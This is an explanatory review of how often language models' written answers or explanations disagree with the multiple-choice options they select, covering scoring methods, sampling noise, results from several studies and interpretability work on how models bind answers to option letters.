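# Consistency between explanations and option choices in language models

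## Two ways of asking a model the same question

People test what a large language model has learned mostly by asking it questions. The model may have to write the answer itself, or it may pick one from a fixed list. Test designers like lists because a program can mark the letter of the chosen option, while free text needs a judge. Quite often, the model's written answer disagrees with the option it picks, even on a fact it has learned.

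In an invented example, a user asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it correctly answers Canberra. In a fresh prompt, the user asks again, adds four options (A. Sydney, B. Melbourne, C. Canberra, D. Perth) and tells the model to reply with one letter. The model outputs A. The answer a model writes when it sees no options is its *free answer*, and the option it selects from a list is its *option choice*. The wrong options are *distractors*. A *mismatch* is a correct free answer or explanation with a wrong option choice, and a *reverse mismatch* is a wrong free answer with a correct option choice. Park, Pyun and Jo (2025), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, start from a mismatch like the one in this example.

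### From a prompt to a letter

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software then picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. A free answer takes many such steps. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues, 2025) writes the answer's probability as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it.

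A *letter-only prompt* makes the model output an option's label in a single step, without written working, so only the probabilities right after the prompt matter. If the options have logits ℓ₁ to ℓₘ, option i has probability exp(ℓᵢ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓₘ)), and the model picks the most probable option. Suppose the logits for A, B, C and D in the Australian example are 3.1, 0.5, 2.8 and 0.2. The probabilities are then 53%, 4%, 40% and 3%, so the model picks A (Sydney), with C (Canberra) not far behind. To choose correctly, the model must know the answer and link it to its symbol on this particular list, which researchers call symbol binding. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) points out that a wrong letter may therefore come from trouble with the question, the format or both.

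Many prompts ask the model to write out its reasoning, called chain of thought, before giving the letter of its answer. The reasoning becomes part of the text that the model continues, so it changes the probabilities of the letter that follows. "Multiple-choice accuracy" can therefore refer to two different procedures, one in which the model gives the letter immediately and one in which it reasons first. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* cites earlier work that found that the letter with the highest first-token probability often differs from the answer the same model gives when it writes at length.

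A language model processes the prompt through a few dozen layers in sequence (36 in the open model Qwen3-8B) to produce the logits. At each token position, the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the *residual stream*, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Attention heads* are components inside the layers that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. Only they can carry information from the line "C. Canberra" to the end of the prompt, where the model outputs the answer letter.

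Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations, and a *linear probe* is a simple classifier that reads one piece of information from them. Park and colleagues save the residual stream at the last token of many multiple-choice prompts, label each saved vector with the correct option and fit a logistic regression, which is little more than a weighted sum of the vector's entries. If the probe does well on new questions, a weighted sum of the activations can recover the information, but this doesn't show that the later layers use it. To test that, researchers have to intervene, usually with *activation steering*, which means changing the activations while the model runs, typically by adding a vector, and checking whether the output changes.

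### Three comparisons that look alike

Papers on this subject compare different pairs of things, so it is easy to misapply a result from one pair to another.

The Canberra example compares a free answer with an option choice, using separate prompts so that neither answer can influence the other. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, made this comparison with six clinical scenarios from real patients. They gave each scenario to seven current systems, including Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, once with options and once as an open question, keeping the patient and the imaging the same. The two verdicts differed in 16 of the 42 pairs.

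Other studies examine single responses in which the model explains first and then names a letter. A mismatch is more surprising here because the model has already written its explanation when it picks an option. *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* (2025) found that in about 9% of the multiple-choice outputs of a Llama model (Meta's open family), a valid calculation led to the wrong option, for instance after a slip in decimals or units. In about another 14% of the Llama outputs, and in 29% of those from Google's Gemma, the model failed to pick "Something else" when that was the right option and kept recalculating until its result matched one of the listed numbers. The letter can also be right when the explanation is wrong. On one *ClinEdge* case, all seven systems chose the correct option but three had misread the image, so the score is 100%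 when graders count only the letter and 57% when they also consider the working.

Researchers can also compare a model's option choice with its activations on the same prompt, which requires no second text. When a probe reads one option from the activations and the model picks another, Park and colleagues call this a knowledge-prediction gap. A correct probe reading is weaker evidence of knowledge than a correct free answer, because the probe has learned from labelled examples and only has to tell the listed options apart. Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might write Sydney when answering freely even though a probe picks out Canberra from the listed options. A correct free answer also does not guarantee that the correct option was readable from the activations when the model chose its letter.

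### Counting the disagreements

A four-cell table is the natural way to record the comparison between separate prompts. The numbers below are invented and cover 100 questions, each asked both ways.

| | Option choice right | Option choice wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free answer right | 74 | 6 | 80 |
| Free answer wrong | 11 | 9 | 20 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

On 100 questions, free answers score 80% and option choices 85%. This five-point gap understates how often the two formats disagree, because 11 questions were right only as option choices and 6 only as free answers, which makes 17 disagreements. The *mismatch rate* is the share of correct free answers for which the option choice was wrong, here 6/80 or 7.5%. It helps to check which denominator a paper uses, since the same six questions make up 6% of all questions and 40% of the 15 wrong option choices.

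The six mismatches can't be calculated from the accuracies, either. With totals of 80 and 85, there could be no mismatches, or as many as 15 if every wrong letter fell on a question with a correct free answer. The mismatch rate could be anywhere from 0 to just under 19%.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, raise the same objection to measuring accuracy separately for each format, because two models can score alike while answering entirely different questions correctly. They instead report the share of questions answered correctly in one format that are also answered correctly in another. From open questions to options, this share is one minus the mismatch rate (74/80 in the table).

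Models can also answer two phrasings of the same question differently. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models yes/no puzzles about who stands in front of whom, then the same puzzles with some statements reworded ("Bob is behind Amy" for "Amy is in front of Bob"). GPT-5-mini scored 70.0% and 72.0% on the two versions, but it got exactly one puzzle right in 32.9% of the pairs.

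When a paper reports only totals, it is still possible to calculate limits on the mismatch rate. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026) had GPT-6-Astra solve 1,080 tasks, first by writing a structured answer and then by selecting among four options. Summed across the three kinds of task, 1,023 written answers and 1,054 selections were correct. The totals for each kind are consistent with between 3 and 26 mismatches, so the mismatch rate on these tasks was at most about 2.5%.

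The *ClinEdge* cases look far worse. Of the 42 pairs, 2 passed in both formats, 10 only in free form, 6 only with options and 24 in neither. So 10 of the 12 pairs that passed in free form failed with options. This figure should not be generalized, because doctors picked the cases expecting models to fail on them, and six of the ten mismatches come from a single scenario about the cervical spine. The graders also failed a correct letter if the reasoning behind it was unsound, so some of the ten may have had the right letter. They noted that a free-form answer could pass by describing every reasonable treatment, which a model can't do when it has to choose one option.

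Reverse mismatches have more ordinary causes, including luck. In the invented table, 20 questions have a wrong free answer, and blind guessing among four options would get about five of them right. Guessing is almost no help on open questions. *Mitigating Cross-Lingual Cultural Inconsistencies in LLMs via Consensus-Driven Preference Optimisation* (2026), which measures whether models give the same answer in different languages, puts chance agreement at 0.25 with four options and at no more than 0.006 without them.

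Another cause is that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) describes a multiple-choice test as measuring whether a model can tell the correct answer from the distractors. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared the two forms on 850 pairs of answers from six chatbots to questions about one day's news. Accuracy was lower without options, by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-4o-mini. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, offered models their own wrong free answers alongside the true one, and all the reasoning models were able to reject their own errors. This result is hard to reconcile with work from 2024 that found models better at generating than at understanding, and it suggests that seeing the correct answer among the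 options often helps reasoning models.

Marking also introduces errors, chiefly for free answers, where many wordings can be correct. Liu and colleagues scored free answers automatically by having three language models vote, and the results agreed with human markers on about 95% of 200 responses. That is respectable, but the remaining 5% is nearly as large as the smallest cell in the table. If the models wrongly accept a free answer and the chosen letter is also wrong, the pair is counted as a mismatch even though both answers were wrong.

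### Why each form needs asking twice

A model may answer the same prompt differently the second time, because the software usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks something other than the most likely token. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. At a temperature of 0.7, two answers from Qwen3 8B to the identical question differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% for two different wordings. Even when the software always took the most likely token, repeated runs differed in 0.2 to 4.9% of cases across the study's models and benchmarks, because the computation itself is not perfectly repeatable.

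Models differ in how consistently they answer a repeated prompt. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) ran the same prompts ten times at a low temperature. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.97 or higher on both of the paper's survey measures, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 and 0.77. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) counts an answer as consistent only if at least nine in ten repeated runs give the same choice.

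This matters for the four-cell table because noise alone can fill its off-diagonal cells. If a model has a 90% chance of answering every question correctly in either format, the format has no effect on its accuracy. One free answer and one option choice will still differ in correctness 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time, slightly more than in the table above.

Asking each form twice lets one subtract the noise. For a given question, let p be the probability of a correct free answer and q that of a correct option choice, and assume that the draws are independent:

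- two free answers disagree with probability 2p(1 − p);
- two option choices disagree with probability 2q(1 − q);
- a free answer and an option choice disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

Subtracting the average disagreement rate within each format from the rate between formats leaves (p − q)², which is zero if the format makes no difference and one if it determines the answer. For example, using invented numbers again, if repeats of the free question disagree on 8 questions in 100 and repeats of the multiple-choice question disagree on 4, the average is 6. That leaves about 11 of the 17 disagreements between formats attributable to the format.

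Few studies do all of this. Jiang and Zhai repeated only the original phrasing. GPT-5's answers matched on 93.7% of identical prompts and 85.7% of rephrased ones, but they caution that the difference is not purely an effect of phrasing, since a model may be less certain under one phrasing than the other. *ClinEdge* has one response per case, and its graders saw the same system answer the same case differently on different dates. Some of its 16 changed verdicts are therefore presumably noise, but it is impossible to tell how many.

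*Compared to What?* (2026) argues that showing an effect larger than sampling noise is only a minimum requirement, because some prompt changes pass that test but have no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. Liu and colleagues guard against this by asking every question in three paraphrases per format and counting it as solved in that format when at least two of the three answers are correct.

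Probe readings need less of this care if researchers take them at the end of the prompt. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) reran models with different batch sizes and numerical precision, and at most 0.14% of probe verdicts changed at the end of the prompt. By the twentieth generated token, up to 4.4% changed, mostly because the generated text itself differed.

A model's answers can also be consistent but wrong. In an earlier round of the ordering puzzles, with 8 to 32 people in the line, Qwen3.5-9B gave the same answer to both phrasings 91 to 98% of the time but was right about half the time, which is chance on a yes/no question. It answered yes almost regardless of the puzzle. Jiang and Zhai also produced this kind of agreement deliberately, by switching off selected attention heads in Qwen3-8B. Agreement between the two phrasings rose from 81% to 93%, while accuracy fell from 64.5%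 to 59% on the original phrasing and from 59.5% to 52% on the other.

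## How often models explain correctly and choose wrongly

Researchers must establish which option the model chose before they can count mismatches. This is harder when the model writes a few sentences before choosing a letter, and some apparent mismatches are really errors by the scoring software.

### Errors in scoring

One early method ignored the written reply. Hendrycks and colleagues, who introduced the exam-style test MMLU in 2021, ended the prompt with "Answer:" and compared the probabilities of the letters A to D as the next token. This method takes little compute and suits a letter-only prompt. But a model trained for conversation may be likely to start with "Let's look at each option", and the letter probabilities then describe a reply it would hardly ever give. Wang and colleagues documented this problem in 2024. That same year, Alzahrani and colleagues found that changing the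 answer-selection method could reorder a leaderboard.

Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025), in *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, recount this history and measure how often each scoring method misreads a response. They ran eight open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, on 5,700 MMLU questions that experts had checked. Each model answered under four prompts: the question and options alone, a request to reason first, a required format such as "Answer: C", and five worked examples. Four people then read a sample of 1,000 responses and recorded which option each one gave, or that it contained no valid answer.

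The researchers compared these human readings with three automatic methods: first-token probabilities, a search of the text for patterns such as "The answer is" followed by a letter, and xFinder, a language model fine-tuned to extract answers. The table shows each method's agreement with the human readings as Cohen's kappa, which discounts chance agreement and is scaled here so that 100 is perfect.

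| Scoring method | Options only | Reason first | Fixed format | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-token probabilities | 74.7 | – | 94.1 | 90.4 |
| Text patterns | 90.7 | 84.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| xFinder (8B version) | 95.8 | 89.7 | 98.4 | 97.3 |
| Another person | 98.2 | 97.0 | 98.7 | 100.0 |

All the automatic methods work well when the prompt dictates the format but get worse when the model writes freely. When models were asked to reason first, the text patterns found no answer in 8.2% of all responses and in 11.3% of responses to science and mathematics questions. A response without a detected answer counts as wrong, even if a person could see that the model had chosen correctly. The choice of method can also change a conclusion. Reasoning first did not improve scores over a fixed format when text patterns extracted the answers (57.6% versus 57.7%), but it did when xFinder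 extracted them (60.3% versus 58.0%).

Responses that contradict themselves are especially troublesome. In one example, a model wrote that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then answered "B. Africa", although Europe was option A. Human readers were instructed to mark such responses as having no valid answer, which would remove them from a count of mismatches. xFinder usually returns a letter for them. Molfese and colleagues built 1,000 responses in which the final answer contradicted the reasoning, and the larger version of xFinder flagged only 1.9% of them as invalid. A study of mismatches should arguably use the final letter, as long as someone also checks the explanation.

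xFinder has another fault that could hide mismatches. When given artificial responses that endorsed no option on MMLU questions, the larger version still returned a letter in 15 to 59% of cases, depending on the wording, and 68 to 75% of those letters were correct. It was apparently solving the questions itself, so it could record a correct choice that the model being tested never made.

### The same question with and without options

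Huang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *LongAudioSpan*, give one of the fullest counts among studies that ask the same question both ways. They wrote 1,080 questions about recordings lasting from ten minutes to over two hours, and posed each question once with four options and once without. They compared the paired answers of five closed models, three of them versions of Google's Gemini and two of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-Omni. Language models scored the free answers from 0 to 1 against a list of criteria. The researchers counted a score of at least 0.8 as a pass and at most 0.2 as a failure, and set aside the 39% of pairs in between.

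The paper gives the four cells for clear passes and failures. Its overall option accuracy, 68.6%, makes it possible to fill in the partial answers as well:

| Free answer | Option choice right | Option choice wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 21% | 6% |
| Partial | 29% | 10% |
| Failure | 19% | 15% |

Among clear cases, reverse mismatches are about three times as common as mismatches (19% against 6%). This ratio depends heavily on how partial answers are counted. If they count as wrong, reverse mismatches rise to 48% of all pairs, while mismatches stay at 6%. If they count as right, reverse mismatches stay at 19% and mismatches rise to 16%. The mismatch rate varies less, at 22% when partial answers count as wrong and 25% when they count as right.

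Neither way of counting is obviously correct. Under the marking scheme, an answer that meets one essential criterion but misses one supporting detail scores 0.67, while an answer with only the supporting detail scores 0.33. Both count as partial, even though the first has answered the question. Most supporting criteria (92%) require a timestamp, and these models are poor at placing events in time. Some of the advantage of options therefore comes from stricter marking of the free answers.

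Still, on questions about when something happened, the models' free-answer score was only 53% of their option score. One question asked when the first customer testimonial begins. All five models picked 08:12 from the list of options, but none gave that time without the list. Two of them quoted the testimonial's opening sentence but gave the wrong time for it. On counting questions, the models did badly in both formats.

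On one benchmark question that asked for a summary, all five models gave the right answer when responding freely but failed to pick it from the options. Four of them chose a more dramatic distractor.

Models can also answer a question correctly from the options without having followed the recording. Given only the questions and options, GPT-5.4 chose correctly 41% of the time, against 25% for random guessing, even though Huang and colleagues had discarded questions that another model could guess without the audio. Some answers in the reverse-mismatch cell must come from eliminating options, so a correct choice there is weak evidence that the model understood the audio.

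The news study, *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, supports the same conclusion. On its 850 pairs from April 2026, the six chatbots were right 86.9% of the time with five options and 70.2 to 71.1% of the time without, depending on which of three language models marked the answers. All three markers agreed on 805 of the 850 free answers, so marking errors are unlikely to explain the 16-point gap. Blind guessing would account for only about 6 points, even if the chatbots had guessed on every question they couldn't answer freely, because one guess in five would have been right.

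The options probably supply clues. In a separate test, the researchers switched off web search and asked about events after the models' training ended. The models still chose correctly on 51 to 61% of the questions, compared with 20% expected by chance. Options might also help a chatbot with web search, since it could search for the names or figures in them, although the study did not test this. The researchers published only the totals for the two formats, so mismatches could make up anywhere from zero to 13% of the pairs.

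The gap is larger for calculations. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested models on 670 atmospheric science problems from an older multiple-choice test. In one condition, the model chose a letter from four options. In the other, it wrote a program whose output had to be within 5% of the correct number. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 94.5% with options and 60.0% without, and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1% and 49.6%.

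To test other explanations for the gap, the researchers widened the tolerance to 20%, so that near misses would count, and corrected the option scores for guessing with the formula (p − ¼)/(1 − ¼), where p is the raw accuracy. Option scores were still 20 to 39 points higher across six models. An audit found that 19 of the 67 templates behind the problems had defective answer keys, and removing the problems built from them reduced the gap to 12 to 27 points. Having to write a program puts some weak models at a disadvantage, but on the researchers' own problems the stronger models did about equally well with a program and with written calculation.

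The written working shows where some of the extra points came from. Models often computed the same wrong value in both conditions, then chose the nearest listed number when the options were shown. In the clearest cases, they wrote that the computed value was not on the list. Ran and colleagues do not count how often this happened. Each case is a reverse mismatch, since the letter is right but the calculation is wrong.

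### Right working, wrong selection

A model that picks the number nearest to its answer can also choose wrongly after correct working. This happens when the correct value is missing from the list and the model should have chosen an option such as "Something else".

*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* tested this situation in late 2024. The researchers used 300 grade-school mathematics problems and 300 deduction problems, each with four specific options plus "Something else". People checked the working in every response, and software checked the selected option.

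The paper reports that 9% of Llama's faulty outputs had valid working followed by an incorrect option. Outputs counted as faulty if the working, the selected option or both were wrong. The figures for overlooking "Something else" are also percentages of faulty outputs. Judging by Llama's accuracies, between a third and three quarters of its outputs were faulty, depending on the task and on how often the two kinds of error occurred together. The 9% is therefore about 3 to 7% of all its multiple-choice outputs.

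The paper's accuracy scores give a firmer measure. If the working is correct in 80% of responses but the selection is correct in only 60%, at least 20% of responses have correct working but a wrong selection. The table shows the results on the mathematics problems, in percent, when the list of options always contained the correct number and when it never did.

| Model | Free answer right | Number listed: working right | Number listed: selection right | Number missing: working right | Number missing: selection right |
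|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.0 | 93.7 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 97.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 | 83.7 | 80.0 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.3 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 76.7 | 19.0 |
| Gemma 7B | 58.7 | 60.7 | 67.3 | 54.0 | 2.0 |

When the list contained the correct number, the selections were about as accurate as the free answers or somewhat better. When "Something else" was correct, the three weaker models worked the problems out almost as well as before, but at least 63% of GPT-3.5's responses, 58% of Llama's and 52% of Gemma's combined correct working with a wrong selection. Renaming the option "None of the above" raised GPT-3.5's selection accuracy from 17% to 32%, so the phrase "Something else" caused some of the errors. Some of the failures may also be scoring errors, because the software matched strings and could have missed a response that rejected every number without naming the last option.

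GPT-4o did not have this problem. It chose "Something else" more often than its working justified. On the deduction problems, it correctly selected that option 84% of the time, but its working was right in only 42% of responses, so at least 42% of responses were reverse mismatches, with the right choice but wrong working.

### Explaining a concept and applying it

Some well-known studies test whether a model that can explain a concept can also use it. People often cite them as evidence that models explain correctly but choose wrongly, though most test something looser than option choice.

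*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that exams work for people because people usually misunderstand a concept in one of a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few good questions will expose the mistake. The paper treats an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a minimal set of questions such that any human interpretation that agrees with f* on the set must be f*. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers every question in the keystone correctly but its interpretation still differs from f*.

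The main experiment uses a definition as the keystone. Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then applied the concepts they had correctly defined by judging whether examples were true instances, writing examples under given constraints, and editing examples so that they did or did not qualify. GPT-4o, for instance, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme but then filled a gap in an ABAB poem with a word that did not rhyme.

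The paper reports a failure rate of 0.55 for judging examples and 0.40 each for writing and editing them. Judging is a yes/no task, so guessing would be wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that 1 would mean chance. The models were actually wrong on about 27.5% of these judgements. The rates for writing and editing were not doubled, so the models found those tasks harder, failing 40% of the time.

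None of these tasks involves choosing from a list of answers. The yes/no judgement comes closest, but it differs from the definition in content, because knowing what a sunk cost fallacy is isn't enough to tell whether a particular Reddit post commits one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than a measured human score. The result is good evidence that a correct definition is a poor guide to how a model will apply a concept, but it does not give a rate of mismatches between explanations and option choices.

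A second experiment in the paper comes closer to testing consistency. Each model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and later, in a separate prompt, judged whether its own text was an example of the concept. Researchers call this kind of agreement generator-validator consistency. Without the doubling, GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32% of cases and the reasoning model o3-mini in 1.5%. The average over nine models was 11%.

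In *Explain-Query-Test* (Asgari Taghanaki and Monteiro, 2025), a model explains a concept, writes multiple-choice questions based on its explanation, and then answers them in new prompts without seeing the explanation. The researchers tested models such as GPT-4o and o1-preview on 20 concepts in each of 14 subjects taken from MMLU-Pro, an established test. Accuracy was generally lower than the same models' scores on MMLU-Pro, and it fell most in subjects such as biology and psychology, where the models had done well on MMLU-Pro.

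The design has a weakness because the model also writes the answer key, and nobody checks it. When the final answer disagrees with the key, the error could be in the explanation, the question, the key or the final answer. The researchers defend this by treating the whole loop as a test of self-consistency, which is reasonable, but a low score therefore doesn't show how often the model explained correctly and then chose wrongly. Random variation is probably not the main cause of the low scores, at least for GPT-4o. When the researchers asked each question in four wordings, GPT-4o chose an average of only 1.2 different letters per question.

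The abstract also describes the results as strongly correlated with MMLU-Pro scores, but the correlation in the body of the paper is 0.36, which accounts for about 13% of the variation.

In *The Generative AI Paradox*, West, Lu and colleagues (2024) directly compared free answers with option choices, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language datasets. They hypothesized that a person who generates answers to a task as well as a model does would be clearly better than the model at understanding them. On 10 of the 13 datasets, at least one of the models matched or beat people at writing answers but did worse than people at selecting them. Both models showed this pattern on 7 datasets.

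A model could fit this pattern without ever writing a correct answer and then selecting a wrong one. If it wrote correct answers 90% of the time and selected them 92% of the time, while people scored 85% and 97%, its results would support the hypothesis even though it was better at selecting than at writing. The marking also differed, because crowd workers accepted any written response that met the requirements of the task, whereas the option choice had one correct answer.

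The paper's clearest finding about option choice is that accuracy depends heavily on the wrong options. GPT-4 picked the right summary of a news article every time when the wrong summaries were on unrelated topics, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate with both kinds. In another experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote a passage and then answered multiple-choice questions about it with the passage in view. The models still made frequent errors, and people who read the same passages did better.

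### Why recognising a fact is usually easier

The comparison with people and the looser marking of written answers partly explain why the 2024 results differ from the large advantage for options in 2026. There is also reason to expect options to help with facts in particular.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, studied how models learn to produce facts and to verify them. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, and trained models on ten paraphrases of each. The models came from four open families and had 3 to 14 billion parameters. After each pass through the data, the researchers asked the model to state each fact and to judge a true version and a false version of it.

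Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a period, a model could reliably accept the right cure and reject a wrong one but could hardly ever name the cure itself. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the ability to produce the original facts collapsed, while the ability to verify them declined slowly and levelled off.

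The paper's explanation is that verification only requires choosing between a few tokens, such as "true" and "false", while producing an answer requires generating a whole sequence from the full vocabulary, with a chance of error at every token. Weak knowledge can therefore be enough to verify an answer but not to produce one. Psychologists have long drawn a similar distinction between recognition and recall in people.

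The same gap appears in commercial models on facts that the web covers only moderately well. GPT-5.4 was right half the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013, but it accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of wrong ones. More reasoning effort did not close the gap, and smaller models in the same family had larger gaps.

In this study, models verified one candidate at a time rather than choosing from a list, but their accuracy gives a rough idea of how much a list could help. Suppose a model judged each of four scores separately, with the accuracy just given, and picked at random among those it accepted, or among all four if it accepted none. If the judgements were independent, it would choose correctly about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for free answers.

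Recognition can also fail while production succeeds. After Davidson and colleagues retrained their models with a new answer to an old question, the models wrote the new answer but still accepted the old one as true as well. Commercial models showed a milder form of this with the weekly music charts. They were less likely to reject a song that had held the same rank in a neighbouring week than a random song from the top ten. On a multiple-choice question, such a model might pick an outdated answer even though it can write the current one, but the study did not test this directly.

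### Which direction is commoner

When a model scores higher with options than without, it must have more reverse mismatches than mismatches, because the difference between the two accuracies equals the difference between the two counts. The table applies this to models tested in 2026, including GPT-6-Astra in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*. Where a paper reports only totals, the table gives limits on each count. All figures are percentages of question pairs, and the ranges for the audio questions come from counting partial answers as either wrong or right.

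| Questions and models | Free answer right | Option choice right | Mismatches | Reverse mismatches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, six chatbots | 70–71 | 87 | 0–13 | 16–30 |
| Long recordings, five models | 27–66 | 69 | 6–16 | 19–48 |
| Atmospheric science, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60 | 95 | 0–6 | 35–40 |
| Atmospheric science, GPT-5.5 | 50 | 80 | 0–20 | 31–50 |
| Structured tasks, GPT-6-Astra | 95 | 98 | 0.3–2.4 | 3–5 |

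Reverse mismatches are more common in every row. They are most frequent when the model must produce an exact value, such as a timestamp or the result of a long calculation, and the list contains that value. Mismatches become common under narrower conditions. The weaker models of 2024 produced many when the correct choice was "Something else", and subtle or striking distractors can cause them in stronger models.

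For frontier models, the mismatch rate varies too much between tasks to summarize in a single figure. It is at most 2.5% for GPT-6-Astra on the structured tasks, but 10 of 12 on the deliberately difficult *ClinEdge* cases. It is 22 to 25% for the five audio models. On the atmospheric calculations, it is at most about 9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro but could be as high as 40% for GPT-5.5, because the totals are consistent with a wide range of rates.

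## How a model turns an answer into an option letter

A model that can answer a question still needs several steps to output the right letter. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) traces these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic. The prompt contained the question "In what year did World War II end?" and the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. It ended with "Answer: (", so that only the letter was missing. Haiku answered B.

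For this prompt, the computation has roughly five steps:

1. Read the question.
2. Judge each year against it.
3. Tie each year to its label.
4. Attend from the end of the prompt to the favoured year.
5. Copy the label of that year to the output.

To give a free answer, the model only reads the question, recalls the year and writes "1945". It doesn't need steps 3 to 5, so a fault in them can make it choose the wrong option even when its free answer is correct. Step 2 also differs between the two forms, because judging a listed year is a different task from recalling one. Misreading the question in step 1 will usually make both answers wrong, so it probably explains few mismatches, unless the options change how the model reads the question.

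The order of the prompt limits where each step can happen. Activations at a token can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. The label "B" comes before "1945", so the activations at the label hold no information about the year. The model can combine the two only at "1945" or later. Much of the evidence below comes from the line break that ends each option.

### Judging the options

Kamath and colleagues describe the residual stream as a sum of *features*, which are directions in the activations that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. On the tokens of 1945, they found active features that they labelled "correct answer". These seemed to arise from features for 1945 as the end of World War II, combined with features for "end of World War 2" in the question. The researchers could not trace the calculation further back because their features did not account for part of the activations.

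The researchers made more progress with yes/no questions. Haiku answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour fitted, and another group did so when it didn't. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one at the input to these heads, Haiku's answer flipped from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18+5=23 from 18+6=23. The researchers found no clear sign that Haiku first recalled the banana's colour and compared it with the stated colour, or that it first calculated the sum.

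A model may use one computation to judge a listed answer and another to produce a free answer. A distractor that passes the first computation's checks could get the "correct answer" feature even if the model can write the right answer unaided. This might be why Davidson and colleagues' retrained models wrote a new answer but still accepted the old one as true, though the link is speculative.

Smaller open models also encode a judgment of each option. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* trained linear probes on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct and Qwen3 8B, using school science questions. The probes could predict whether the model would pick an option from the activations at the line break after it, weakly in early layers and much better from the middle layers on. The same probes perfectly separated right from wrong options on a different task, in which the prompt states an object's colour and then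 asks what it is. The signal is apparently not specific to science questions, although both tasks used the same prompt format.

### Tying content to labels

Much of the research on the circuit that turns an answer into an option letter goes back to *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), which studied Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind. The paper scored three sizes of the model on MMLU in two ways, by the probability of the correct letter and by the probability of the correct option's text. The version with 7 billion parameters scored 26% by letter, close to the 25% expected by chance, and 32% by text, so it had a little of the knowledge but could not express it as a letter. The 70-billion version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text.

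A second test asked which option was identical to a given word, which required no knowledge. Only the 70-billion-parameter model did better than chance. The smaller models spread their probability evenly over A, B, C and D, so they had learned to reply with a letter but not how to choose the right one.

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, made the same separation in newer open models with prompts such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" After three worked examples and without options, every model they tested named the colour 100% of the time. With four lettered options, most models still scored at or near 100%, but some did not. Their errors are unusually clear examples of mismatch, because these models can repeat the answer from the prompt but lack symbol binding.

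Olmo 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, learned this between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps. Across versions saved during that period, its accuracy on the lettered colour questions rose from near chance to near 100%, while it was still poor at harder tests. At that stage, the model ranked the right letter first by only a small margin, which grew with further training. Even the finished model had small and variable margins on datasets that were difficult for it, including on questions it got right. When the margin is narrow, a slight preference for one label may be enough to change the choice.

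Models seem to choose an option's content before linking it to a letter. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* trained probes to identify the winning option, then reassigned the letters at random but kept the options in the same order. At the line break after the last option, probes could still decode the winner's position in the list from the middle layers, but not its new letter. They could decode the letter only in later layers, at the tokens of "Answer: (". A model could therefore choose one option's content and then link it to the wrong letter.

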